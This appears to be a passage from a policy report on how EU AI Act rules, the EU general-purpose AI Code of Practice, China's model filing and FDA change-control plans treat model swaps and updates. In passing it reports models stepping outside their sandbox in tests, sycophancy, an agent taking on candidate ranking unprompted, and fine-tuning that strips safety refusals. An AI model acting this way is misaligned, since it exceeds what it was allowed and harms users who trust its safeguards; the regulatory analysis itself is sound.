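A provider can reduce its later work by describing more possible changes at the start. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice because it determines when somebody must repeat the assessment and who pays for it. A vendor whose file covers one version of one model may need to consider a new assessment with every release. Another vendor might assess the tool for any model that passes a fixed set of tests, so its assurance would depend more on the tests than on any one model.

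The second approach is reasonable only if the vendor's tests suit models that did not exist when the tests were written. Tests for a model that only reads text would miss faults in one that also judges photographs or can search the web for an applicant's social media accounts. A plan could guard against this by excluding replacements with new kinds of input or new tools. Medical device regulators go further and review some plans for future changes in advance.

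Schnurr wants routine changes to stay outside the rules as far as possible, because providers might otherwise delay improvements to avoid new paperwork. But this is at least as good a reason for a quick, predictable assessment as for no assessment at all. Replacing the model can also change far more than a typical repair does.

### Many small changes

Updates that are harmless individually can be harmful together. A retailer may use the vendor's settings to lower the score an applicant needs to be shortlisted, or to change how much weight the tool gives to experience. The vendor may retrain the model each year on recent applications. The tool's name and purpose stay the same, but each of these changes can affect who gets an interview.

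Suppose the vendor compares every update with the version immediately before it and ignores differences of one percentage point or less. Seven updates that each raise the wrongful rejection rate for older applicants by one point would take it from 11% to 18%, the same as model B's, and none would prompt a closer look. Comparing each version with the one originally assessed would reveal the problem after the second update, when the rate reached 13%.

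Schnurr suggests that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act's implementation, could require a periodic check on whether a series of minor updates has added up to a substantial change. He adds that the benefit must be weighed against the extra work for providers. For qualities with declared limits, the check should add little work because the vendor already has the tests. It would be most useful for qualities that nobody thought to limit, such as the reasons the tool gives recruiters, which could change gradually.

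### Systems that feed one another

The Act's definition compares one system with its own earlier assessment, but a change in one system can also make another unsafe. Schnurr illustrates this with a hospital that has bought four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates the risk that a patient will die or have serious complications after an operation. System B uses A's estimate when advising on anaesthetic doses. System C watches patients on the ward and sets its alarms more sensitively for those A rated high-risk. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds.

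System A's vendor then recalibrates its model on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had planned this update, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But B and C were validated with A's old scores. If C treats any score above 0.70 as high-risk, and the recalibration lowers a patient's score from 0.74 to 0.66 (invented figures), C will now use its looser alarm settings for her, although neither her condition nor C's software has changed.

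The vendors may not have made any substantial modification, and all four may hold valid assessments. Schnurr therefore asks who should be responsible for the combination. The hospital knows how the systems connect but may not know how C's vendor chose the threshold of 0.70, and A's vendor may not know that C exists. The Act requires suppliers to share information and providers to monitor their systems in use. These duties could help, but neither clearly settles who should be responsible. As a practical safeguard, each vendor could state which versions of the other systems it tested with, and the hospital could test the systems together when one of them changes.

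### General-purpose systems with no assessed baseline

The test for substantial modification requires an earlier assessment to compare against, and a general-purpose chat assistant usually has none. A company may give such an assistant to all its staff, including recruiters. The recruiters still rank candidates themselves, but they ask it to summarise CVs, and some begin asking for tables that compare candidates' skills and experience.

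At some point this could amount to giving the assistant a high-risk purpose, which would make the employer a provider under point (c). Schnurr finds it unclear where that point lies. He describes a similar case at a university, where lecturers use an assistant to write exam questions and model answers but mark the exams themselves. A low threshold would turn many ordinary employers and universities into providers, with duties designed for companies that build such systems, while a high one would let a chat assistant heavily influence hiring without anybody having assessed it for that use.

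Under Article 6(3), a provider can classify a system with a purpose listed in Annex III as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only does preparatory work. The provider must document its reasons, and authorities can overrule the classification. While the classification stands, the rules on substantially modifying a high-risk system do not apply, so the provider could replace the model without assessing whether the change is substantial. But if the new model summarises applications more selectively, the original reasons might no longer hold.

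Agents make this harder still. An agent with access to a company's files and email might start comparing job candidates as one step in a broader task, without being told to. Point (c) refers to somebody changing the system's intended purpose, but no person has clearly done that here. Schnurr asks for guidance on how to divide responsibility between the agent's provider and the organisation using it. In the meantime, employers can restrict which files an agent can open.

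### The Cyber Resilience Act's test for updates

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products from baby monitors to apps, has a very similar definition of a substantial change, and official guidance on it already exists. Under that Act, a change is substantial if it affects compliance with the law's security requirements or alters the purpose for which the product was assessed. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announced the final, non-binding guidance on 27 July 2026.

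Under the guidance, assessing a software update means checking whether it opens new routes for an attack, makes new kinds of attack possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of attacks the manufacturer had already considered. The size of an update is a poor guide to whether it is substantial. The law firm Lewis Silkin quotes a passage under which a security update that adds no risk and keeps the same purpose is not substantial, even if it involves "significant technical changes".

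The March draft illustrates the approach with invented products. Adding group chat to a messaging app was not substantial, because the manufacturer had assessed that feature before the first release. A much smaller change, a "remember me" option at login, was substantial because it stored login tokens that a thief could steal, a risk the manufacturer had not considered. Replacing an encryption system with one that relied on another company's key service was also substantial, even though the aim was better security.

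The encryption example is the closest to a model swap. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* reports that, under the final guidance, a security update may be a substantial modification if it changes a product's dependencies in an unforeseen way, for instance by materially altering its data flows. By the same reasoning, a vendor that moves its hiring tool from a model on its own servers to one hosted by another company should reconsider the risks, even if both models rank candidates identically.

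Schnurr recommends the guidance to the AI Office for its method, not its thresholds. The main danger in a hiring tool is that it can treat people unfairly while working exactly as its maker intended, and questions about attackers do not cover this. The Cyber Resilience Act will also seldom apply directly to such a tool. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that software customers only access remotely usually falls outside the Act.

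### The new dates and tools already on sale

None of the duties on high-risk systems apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU's amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under existing safety laws. EU legislators said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were late. Until December 2027, a vendor can replace the model in a hiring tool without a conformity assessment under the Act, though other laws, such as anti-discrimination law, still apply.

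Some tools will stay exempt for longer because Article 111(2) gives a grace period to high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date. According to the amending regulation, a vendor that lawfully supplied one copy before that date can keep supplying others of the same "type and model" without further certification, as long as the design stays the same. "Model" here has its everyday commercial meaning, as in a model of car, so the exemption attaches to a version of the product.

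A significant design change after the cut-off ends the exemption, and the provider must then comply with all the high-risk rules, including the conformity assessment. For example, a vendor might first sell its hiring tool in spring 2026 and replace the underlying model in 2028. If the replacement is a significant design change, the vendor must assess the tool for the first time, with no earlier assessment for comparison. A vendor that expects to replace the model would be wise to test the old one thoroughly while it is still available.

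It is uncertain whether every model swap would count. The Act uses "significant change" to the design in Article 111(2) and "substantial modification" elsewhere, and the two phrases may not mean the same thing. Switching to a different supplier's model would be hard to describe as keeping the same design, but moving to a minor new version from the same supplier is more debatable. The exemption also gives vendors a reason to keep an old model even when a newer one would treat applicants more fairly.

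The Cyber Resilience Act is less strict on older products. The March draft of the Commission's guidance would have required a substantially modified product from before December 2027 to comply fully, but the final version requires only the modified part to comply. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group that asked for this change during the consultation, welcomes it in *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*. The rule works for a product whose parts have separate risks, but it would be hard to apply to a hiring tool, because the model affects almost everything the tool does.

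The Commission has promised guidelines on what substantial modification means under the AI Act, but appears not to have published them by early December 2026. In May it published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which help providers decide whether a system is high-risk. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, note that these deal only with classification and that guidance on compliance is to follow. In June, Schnurr was still making recommendations for the future guidelines on substantial modification. The amending regulation calls for supporting measures "in due time" and sets a deadline of 2 September 2027 for guidance on monitoring systems after release, three months before the rules begin to apply to hiring tools.

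## Rules that attach to the model: the EU's general-purpose AI rules and China's filing system

The AI Act regulates a hiring tool as a system, but a separate chapter covers the general-purpose models inside such tools. That chapter places duties on the model's developer, whatever name a customer's product carries. To apply these duties, the European Commission had to decide when a changed model still counts as the same model. China also applies its main check to the model, but it requires apps to display the name of the model they use.

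### One pre-training run, one model

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the amount of computation in training as a rough test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the EU's AI Act presumes that the model is among the most capable and poses *systemic risk*, meaning risk large enough to affect the whole EU market. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce those risks. Developers of other general-purpose models mainly have documentation and copyright duties.

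Under paragraph 23 of the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, which gives the network its general abilities. Everything the provider later develops from that run, before or after release, is part of the same model, including work another company does on the provider's behalf.

Versions that behave very differently can therefore count as one model under the law. On this reading, the sycophantic GPT-4o of April 2025 and the version OpenAI restored a few days later would be the same model. So would Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 if Anthropic built both from one pre-training run, even though Mythos 5 used things from outside its sandbox about twelve times as often as Mythos 5.2 in tests.

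A product can also keep its name when its legal model changes, as the tutor Ada does when its maker rents a cheaper model from a different developer in January. A new version number doesn't show whether the legal model has changed, because a developer can give a new number to a model from an old run after further training, or keep a familiar name for a model from a new run.

The guidelines define a model broadly because boundaries between versions would be hard to draw. This also prevents a provider from avoiding its duties by renaming a model. The provider must keep the technical documentation up to date throughout the model's lifecycle and, for a model with systemic risk, continue assessing the risks.

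The guidelines do not say which lifecycle a model belongs to if a developer makes it by merging the weights of two models from separate pre-training runs. They do say that the merged model's computation includes what went into both sets of weights. *Distillation*, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, raises a similar problem, because the small model has its own weights and its developer need not count the computation that trained the larger one.

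The definition also affects deadlines. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but those whose models were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The guidelines apply this extra time to older models "throughout their entire lifecycle". A version released in December 2026 would therefore seem to qualify if its pre-training run had already produced a model that was on the market before August 2025. A rival that released a model from a new run that day would have to comply at once.

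The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### The one-third rule for outside modifiers

Different rules apply when another company changes the model. It becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of this, the guidelines ask whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original:

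C(modification) > C(original) / 3

Suppose the original model took 6 × 10^24 operations to train. A company that uses 5 × 10^23 operations, about 8% of that amount, to train it further on legal documents stays below the threshold of 2 × 10^24. Another company that uses 2.5 × 10^24 operations to teach the model new languages would become a provider. Cases near the threshold are harder to settle because the guidelines accept estimates of training computation that are within 30% of the true figure.

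The original developer could use the same 2.5 × 10^24 operations, or far more, without creating a new model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the final text explicitly applies the threshold only to outsiders. The difference makes some sense because the original developer already has duties for the whole lifecycle, while an outside company has none under this chapter until it becomes a provider. Further training can still change the original developer's duties. If the developer adds 5 × 10^24 operations to the model in the example, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^25, and what is legally still the same model moves into the class presumed to pose systemic risk.

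An outside company often doesn't know how much computation went into the original model. If it cannot reasonably find out or estimate the amount, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold of a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The substitute can be much stricter than the real threshold. If a developer used 3 × 10^26 operations, the real threshold would be a third of that, or 10^26. A customer that added 5 × 10^24, less than 2% of the original amount, would still exceed the substitute and could become a provider because the developer didn't disclose its figure.

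Anyone who becomes a provider by modifying a model normally has duties only for the modification. They must document what they changed, and their copyright policy and summary of training data need to cover only the data they added. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The new provider must then notify the Commission and assess and reduce systemic risks.

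### Small changes below the threshold

Computation is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. As the fine-tuning experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed, ten harmful examples can undo much of a model's safety training. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations for each of a model's weights and each token of training text. If a model has 100 billion weights and a customer fine-tunes it on 25,000 tokens, counting repetitions, the computation is

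6 × 10^11 × 25,000 = 1.5 × 10^16 operations

This is about 130 million times less than the threshold of 2 × 10^24 in the earlier example. Such a customer could sell a model that no longer refuses dangerous requests and still not count as its provider.

The European Commission accepts that very few modifiers will reach the threshold for becoming providers. According to its *General FAQ*, this happens only in exceptional circumstances, so most developers can build on existing models without heavy paperwork. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, also describes the thresholds as relatively high. The guidelines present the rule as mainly meant for the future, when companies may use more computation to modify models.

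One reply to the criticism is that the threshold is only an indication, so the Commission could in principle find that a tiny modification had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. The Commission's FAQ makes this seem unlikely, because it describes the rule only in terms of the one-third figure. A more convincing reply is that the original developer should have prepared for such tampering. The EU's Code of Practice requires a developer's safeguards to withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning. That puts the duty on the company that knows the model best, but it does nothing to inform the modifier's customers that the original test results may no longer hold.

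### What a Model Report contains

Developers can show that they meet the Act's duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that do not sign it must show that they comply in some other way. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out what developers of models with systemic risk agree to do.

The central document is the Model Report, which a company gives to the AI Office by the time it puts a model on the market. It describes the model's design, training, abilities and expected uses, and includes the system prompt. It also describes the versions that are or will be available, including how their safeguards and risks differ. Fable and Mythos, which share their weights but have different filters, would each need a description. Under the Code's glossary, one model may have many versions, with different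 fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. The Code thus restores some of the distinctions between versions that the guidelines remove, while still treating the versions as one legal model.

The report must justify the company's conclusion that the systemic risks are acceptable, including its margin for error. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that audits should name their assumptions. Under the Code, however, a failed assumption leads to an update and does not automatically end the assurance.

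The evidence includes all test results relevant to those risks and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The company describes its safeguards and their limitations, adds any available reports from outside evaluators, and outlines how it intends to develop the model over the next six months. It also reports anything about the model that materially changes the wider risks from AI, such as reasoning that is harder for people to read or a new training method.

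Every Model Report must cover four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for other risks, but the chapter concerns very large-scale ones. A company could therefore judge a model acceptable in its Model Report without testing how it helps a twelve-year-old with homework.

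Samwald and colleagues say the chapter applies to models, not systems, but they want companies to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software that may surround a model and the computing power it will have in use. Tests must also match the tools and software the company expects the model to have. The assurance therefore attaches to the model but depends on assumptions about the systems in which people will use it.

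### When the report must be updated

Measure 7.6 of the Code requires an update when a company has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been "materially undermined". It gives five examples of such grounds:

- a condition that the company had listed as defeating its justification has come about;
- the model's abilities, tendencies or possible actions have changed materially, or will do so, for instance through further training, new tools or more *inference compute*, the computation a model uses while answering;
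- people use the model differently, or have built it into different systems, to a material degree;
- the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss;
- new evidence or better testing methods suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

The list includes several changes that don't alter the model's weights. For example, OpenAI's "thinking-pro" setting gave an existing model more computation for each answer, and OpenAI relied on the model's earlier safety results. Under the Code, a signatory could still rely on earlier results if it had good reason to think the extra computation made no material difference. If the extra computation made the model much better at planning cyberattacks, the signatory would have to update its report.

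A company usually has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish an update. But if a deliberate change to the model triggers the update and the company plans to release that change, it must complete the updated report and a full assessment of systemic risks before the release. It may reuse parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate. New tests could take a while, since the Code suggests evaluators need at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

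This duty might not have stopped the GPT-4o update of April 2025, even if the Code had existed then. OpenAI regarded the update as a modest change to the model's personality, and a company that sees no threat to its justification has no reason to revisit it. It is also debatable whether sycophancy would have counted as a systemic risk, although the Code mentions public mental health among the areas to consider and hundreds of millions of people used the model.

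The duty applies only when the justification has weakened, so a company can normally release a fix for a dangerous fault at once, provided it has no reason to think the fix creates another risk. The company makes this judgement itself, but it must also run quicker tests at points it has set in advance, such as after a certain period, at a stage of training, or when the model gains new users or tools. These tests could show that a supposedly minor change needs a full assessment.

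Companies must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months if the model is among the most capable they have on the market. Samwald and colleagues allow three exceptions:

- the model's abilities, tendencies and possible actions have not changed since the last report or update;
- the company will release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the company has identified.

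Each update to a Model Report has a version number, a date and a list of changes, and the AI Office gets access within five business days of the company's final approval. For the public, companies publish only a summary, and only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can also remove sensitive material from it. An outsider may therefore be unable to match the ChatGPT or Claude version in use to a particular Model Report.

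### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Appendix 2 of the Code allows a company to rely partly on evidence from an earlier model. The comparison is between single versions, and the company makes it separately for each systemic risk. It first needs a *safe reference model*, which must meet all three of these conditions:

1. The model was on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out in July 2025. Alternatively, it has been through the full assessment, the company found its systemic risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
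2. The company has sufficient knowledge of its characteristics, such as its architecture, abilities, tendencies, possible actions and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the company's own models, and for others if the company has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its systemic risks are unacceptable.

The new model counts as similarly safe or safer for a given risk only if it meets three further conditions:

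1. After identifying the risks, the company does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which this risk could arise, compared with the reference model.
2. On all relevant light-weight benchmarks, which must be at least state of the art, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk.
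3. No known difference in the models' characteristics could reasonably be expected to increase the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

The company must allow a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in what it knows about the reference model. It must also justify the comparison in its Model Report.

Suppose a reference model scores 62 on biology tests and 48 on hacking tests, and a new model scores 61 and 57. The company might treat the new model as similarly safe for biological risks, but it could not do so for cyberattacks because the new model's hacking score is higher. Good behaviour does not make up for greater ability in this comparison. For example, Mythos 5.2 misused its surroundings less often than Mythos 5 but was better at finding software flaws, so it would be hard to describe as similarly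 safe for cyberattacks.

A company that meets the conditions does not have to bring in outside evaluators for that risk before release, or give them free access afterwards. It may also skip publishing a summary and, if the model qualifies for every risk, sending the six-monthly update. These exemptions spare the company considerable work, and they make sense for a smaller or weaker version of a model that people have already examined closely.

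The weakest part is the first condition for a reference model, which lets a model that was on sale before July 2025 qualify without having been through the Code's assessment. The other conditions exclude models with known problems, but a model may have no known problems because nobody looked for them. The comparison relies on lightweight benchmarks and known differences, so it could also miss a new tendency that appears only in long conversations or with unusual tools.

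Small increases could also add up, as with the hiring tool, because the appendix lets a company disregard minor gains over the reference model and does not require it to keep using the same reference. If a reference model turns out not to be safe, the Code gives the company six months to find another or complete the work it had skipped.

### A model swap can change the supervisor

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through the AI Office. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 88 still gives the Commission this exclusive power after this year's amendments. National authorities generally supervise the systems built on those models and can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules.

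Article 75(1) makes an exception when the same company develops both the general-purpose model and the system. The 2024 text gave the AI Office powers to supervise such systems. The EU's amending regulation made the Office's authority exclusive and extended it to systems whose developer belongs to the same undertaking (roughly, the same corporate group) as the model's developer. These changes have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

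A model swap can therefore change who supervises a product. Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model and uses it in its own hiring tool. The AI Office supervises both. If the company replaces its model with one from an unrelated firm, a national authority starts supervising the tool, even if the tool looks and behaves exactly as before. The AI Office supervises the new model through its developer. If the company had switched to another of its own models instead, the AI Office would have kept supervising the tool, even if the tool's behavior had changed.

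A company under the AI Office reports serious incidents involving high-risk systems to that office, which passes the reports on to the national authority where the company is based. After the swap, the company would report to national authorities directly. The new supervisor may know little about the tool's history, so the company would be wise to give it the earlier test results and an account of what has changed. If the hiring company bought the firm that supplied its model, the takeover could have a similar effect without any technical change.

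National authorities supervise several kinds of AI system regardless of who made the model, including products under the EU's existing safety laws, such as toys, and AI used in critical infrastructure or the administration of justice. Certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions are also exceptions. By contrast, the AI Office supervises any AI system built into a very large online platform, such as a chatbot, even if the platform rents the model from somebody else.

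CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has so far mainly held technical talks with companies about compliance, and that it expected these to intensify after August 2026. The office intends to use its formal powers when talks are not enough. Those powers include testing models, ordering their recall, and fining developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

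### China: filing a model and registering an app

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Regulators interpret this condition broadly. They also run a separate filing procedure for generative AI services, which lawyers and companies often call "large model filing".

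A provider applies to its provincial cyberspace office, which reviews the application and then passes it to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, for a second review. The application includes the provider's own security assessment, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Services that pass review go on a public list with the model's name, the company, the filing number and the date.

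*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, issued by a Chinese standards committee in 2024, sets out the tests. A provider needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of sampled questions that it should not answer and no more than 5% of those that it should. The tests cover discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing, but also political content that the authorities prohibit, so a filing certifies something different from what a European or American reader might mean by safety.

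An app that uses somebody else's filed model has an easier route. The national regulator explained in January 2025 that apps and features that directly call a filed model, through a programming interface or otherwise, register with the local cyberspace office. The registration relies on the assessment behind the model's filing. A company that trains the model further is no longer just calling it, so it would probably need its own filing. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the full filing, 238 of them in 2024, and local offices had registered another 105 apps and features that year.

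Apps must also show users which model they use. An announcement in April 2024 required apps already online to display the model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the product's information page. The January 2025 announcement extended this requirement to registered apps, which receive their own number. A parent in Shanghai can therefore find at least the name of the model a tutoring app uses without asking the company or sending the app test questions.

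### When a Chinese app changes models

Neither national announcement sets out a procedure for an app that switches from one filed model to another. But the app must display the name and number of the model it uses, so the company must update both when it switches. Its registration may not carry over, because the company registered the app as a user of a particular model. Provincial offices handle registrations, so a careful company would ask its own office before switching.

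The older rules on algorithms, to which the Interim Measures refer, are more specific. A company must update its algorithm filing within ten working days of a change to the filed details, so an app could run for up to two weeks with an outdated filing. The EU Code instead requires companies to finish a new assessment before releasing certain changes.

Switching to an unfiled model is much riskier. The 2024 standards document requires providers that build on another company's model to use a filed one. A Chinese version of Ada could not rely on its old registration if its maker switched from a filed Chinese model to an unfiled foreign one, even if the foreign model did better in every test.

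The rules are looser when the supplier updates a model that keeps its name. Under the standards document, providers are supposed to repeat their own security assessment after an important update, but they decide which updates are important. Outsiders can't use the filing number to spot such an update. The number for Baidu's chatbot Wenxin Yiyan (Ernie Bot in English) consisted of "Beijing", the name in Roman letters and a date in August 2023, none of which identifies a set of weights. In Ristea and Mavroudis's terms, a claim attached to such a number can become unbound while the number on the app's page remains correct.

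### Ada under the two sets of rules

In the EU, the developer of Ada's new model must give the tutoring firm information about the model's abilities and limits and keep that information up to date, unless an exemption for open-source models applies. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also assess it. The rules for general-purpose models do not require the firm to show parents the new model's name or to test Ada again. Any such duty would have to come from other law, such as the rules on high-risk systems if schools used Ada to mark exams, or consumer law if Ada's advertising became misleading.

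In China, the tutoring firm would have to display the new model's name and number, so a parent who looked could notice the January swap. But the registration would still rest on tests of the model's answers to general questions, which would not show whether Ada, with its own instructions and filters, helped a child who had been bullied. A parent would still need a test of Ada itself to learn whether the swap mattered.

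## Medical devices: approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can clear a change of model in a medical device before the new model exists. Since December 2022, US law has let a manufacturer include a plan of future changes in its application for a device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it tests them in the agreed way. The AI Act's exception for planned changes is similar, but under the Act the vendor of a hiring tool assesses its own plan.

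### What the FDA clears

Manufacturers most often use a route called *510(k)*, in which they show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. *De Novo* classification is for new kinds of device with no predicate, and *premarket approval* is for the highest-risk devices. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised change plans through all three routes.

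Whichever route a manufacturer takes, the FDA's decision covers a device for stated uses. One example is Fibresolve, software from Imvaria that checks CT scans of the lungs for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. It returns either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive". In its November 2025 clearance letter, the FDA (2025) found Fibresolve equivalent to its predicate only "for the indications for use stated in the enclosure". These limit it to use by lung specialists who will also weigh other evidence, for patients over 22 with suggestive symptoms.

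The trade name appears in the clearance letter but matters little to the decision. A distributor can sell another company's cleared device under its own label without a new 510(k) if it meets certain conditions. A manufacturer needs a new 510(k) if it makes a major change to the device's intended use, even if it keeps the name.

### When a software change needs a new submission

A manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how to apply this rule to software. The manufacturer makes the first decision and must keep a record that FDA investigators can inspect. It works through four questions:

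1. Is the change solely to strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect? If so, a record is usually enough.
2. Does it solely return the device to the specification the FDA last cleared? Again, a record is usually enough.
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control, or require a new or altered safeguard against such harm? If so, the manufacturer probably needs a new 510(k).
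4. Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance tied to the intended use? If so, the answer is the same.

Even a software change intended to make patients significantly safer will probably require the manufacturer to get a new 510(k). By contrast, a hiring tool that became fairer might not need a new assessment under the narrower reading of EU product rules.

A manufacturer must make a submission to the FDA if its risk assessment finds that a change *could* significantly affect safety, even when its routine tests go well. The FDA also warns that completely rewriting a core algorithm may require a submission even if the performance claims and risks stay the same. Without a plan, replacing Fibresolve's model would therefore very probably have required a submission, but changing the company logo on every screen probably would not, even if programmers had to edit many files.

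The manufacturer must compare each new version with the last version the FDA cleared, rather than the one immediately before it. This comparison would also have caught the hiring tool's seven small updates.

### The three parts of a plan

The FDA calls its version of a change-control plan a *predetermined change control plan*. It published its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The details below come from the 2024 version, and the current 2025 version keeps the same three parts.

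The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data, accepting scans from more machines, and improving results for a subgroup of the patients already covered. The description also states whether people or software will make the changes, how often, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

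The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It fixes the pass marks beforehand and keeps the test data separate from the training data. The manufacturer compares a new version with both the original device and the current version. If a change fails for a reason the manufacturer cannot resolve, it must record the failure and abandon the change. It may repeat the test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. That exception is reasonable for a corrupted file, but a manufacturer could abuse it by looking for excuses until a version passed.

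In the *impact assessment*, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including unintended bias. It also considers how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect is. This should reveal problems like the one with OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025, which combined changes that had each looked beneficial on their own.

The FDA illustrates the limits of advance approval with a hypothetical monitor that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The monitor's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided the monitor does not miss appreciably more cases of real instability. The manufacturer retrains the model and finds that it can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer cannot advertise this ability without a new submission, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

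In another example, software recommends ventilator settings, and the plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it for patients with a particular condition. The manufacturer makes that change but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so the change also needs a new submission. Selling a device that departs from its plan can be illegal, and the FDA can seek to have such devices seized.

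### Fibresolve's second version

The FDA first authorised Fibresolve in 2024, without a change plan. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* describes a test on 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF. The device's *sensitivity* (the share of patients with IPF whom it flagged) was 41%, and its *specificity* (the share of patients without IPF whom it did not flag) was 87%.

The FDA objected that both of Imvaria's comparisons favoured the device. Imvaria had compared the device's sensitivity with that of a panel of experts, who flagged few patients, and its specificity with a fixed benchmark of 80%, which was well below the experts' own specificity. The FDA still found a "small probable benefit", but it required a further study after release, partly because the test scans dated from 2005 to 2018 and might not represent modern equipment.

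Imvaria added the plan through a 510(k) in 2025. The plan permits a new model architecture, new training data, and extra inputs such as age, sex and lung function. The CT scan must remain an input, and the FDA requires "at minimum, non-inferior absolute performance". Imvaria could therefore replace much of what produced the original results and keep the product's name.

Imvaria has since developed a second version, which combines the original network with another of a different design that also takes in the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, July 2026), written partly by Imvaria employees, reports how the new version performed on the same 300 patients. The paper dates the plan to the original authorisation, but the FDA's records show that the plan came later.

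| Measure, all 300 patients | Limit | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity | Above 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| Change in sensitivity (95% interval) | No more than 10 points worse | – | −1.2 to +9.1 points |
| Change in specificity (95% interval) | No more than 10 points worse | – | −0.5 to +3.7 points |

The last two rows report a *non-inferiority* test, which version 2 passed comfortably. The data had to make a loss of more than ten percentage points from version 1 implausible, but version 2 did not have to be better.

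The two versions agreed on 290 of the 300 patients. Version 1 was right about 222 and version 2 about 228, so version 2 must have corrected eight of version 1's mistakes and introduced two of its own. It therefore preserved 220 of the 222 correct answers, which is 99% on Bansal and colleagues' compatibility score. Doctors who had learned when to trust version 1 would rarely be misled by trusting version 2 in the same cases.

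Testing both versions on the same patients makes this comparison precise, because any difference comes from the software. It does not address the FDA's original worry about old scans, and the more often a company reuses the same patients, the more likely it is to choose changes that happen to suit them. The overall figures also include scans with slices too thick for the device's approved use. Among the 137 patients with suitable scans, version 2's specificity was 84.5%, with an interval from 76.0% to 90.4%. This does not establish that version 2 exceeds the 80% limit in its approved use, though version 1's result did not establish that either.

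Version 2 falls back to the original model if a patient's lung capacity is missing, as it was for 29 of the 300. Two patients in the same clinic may therefore get answers from different models under one product name, although in this case the manufacturer has reported results for each route.

### What a hospital can find out

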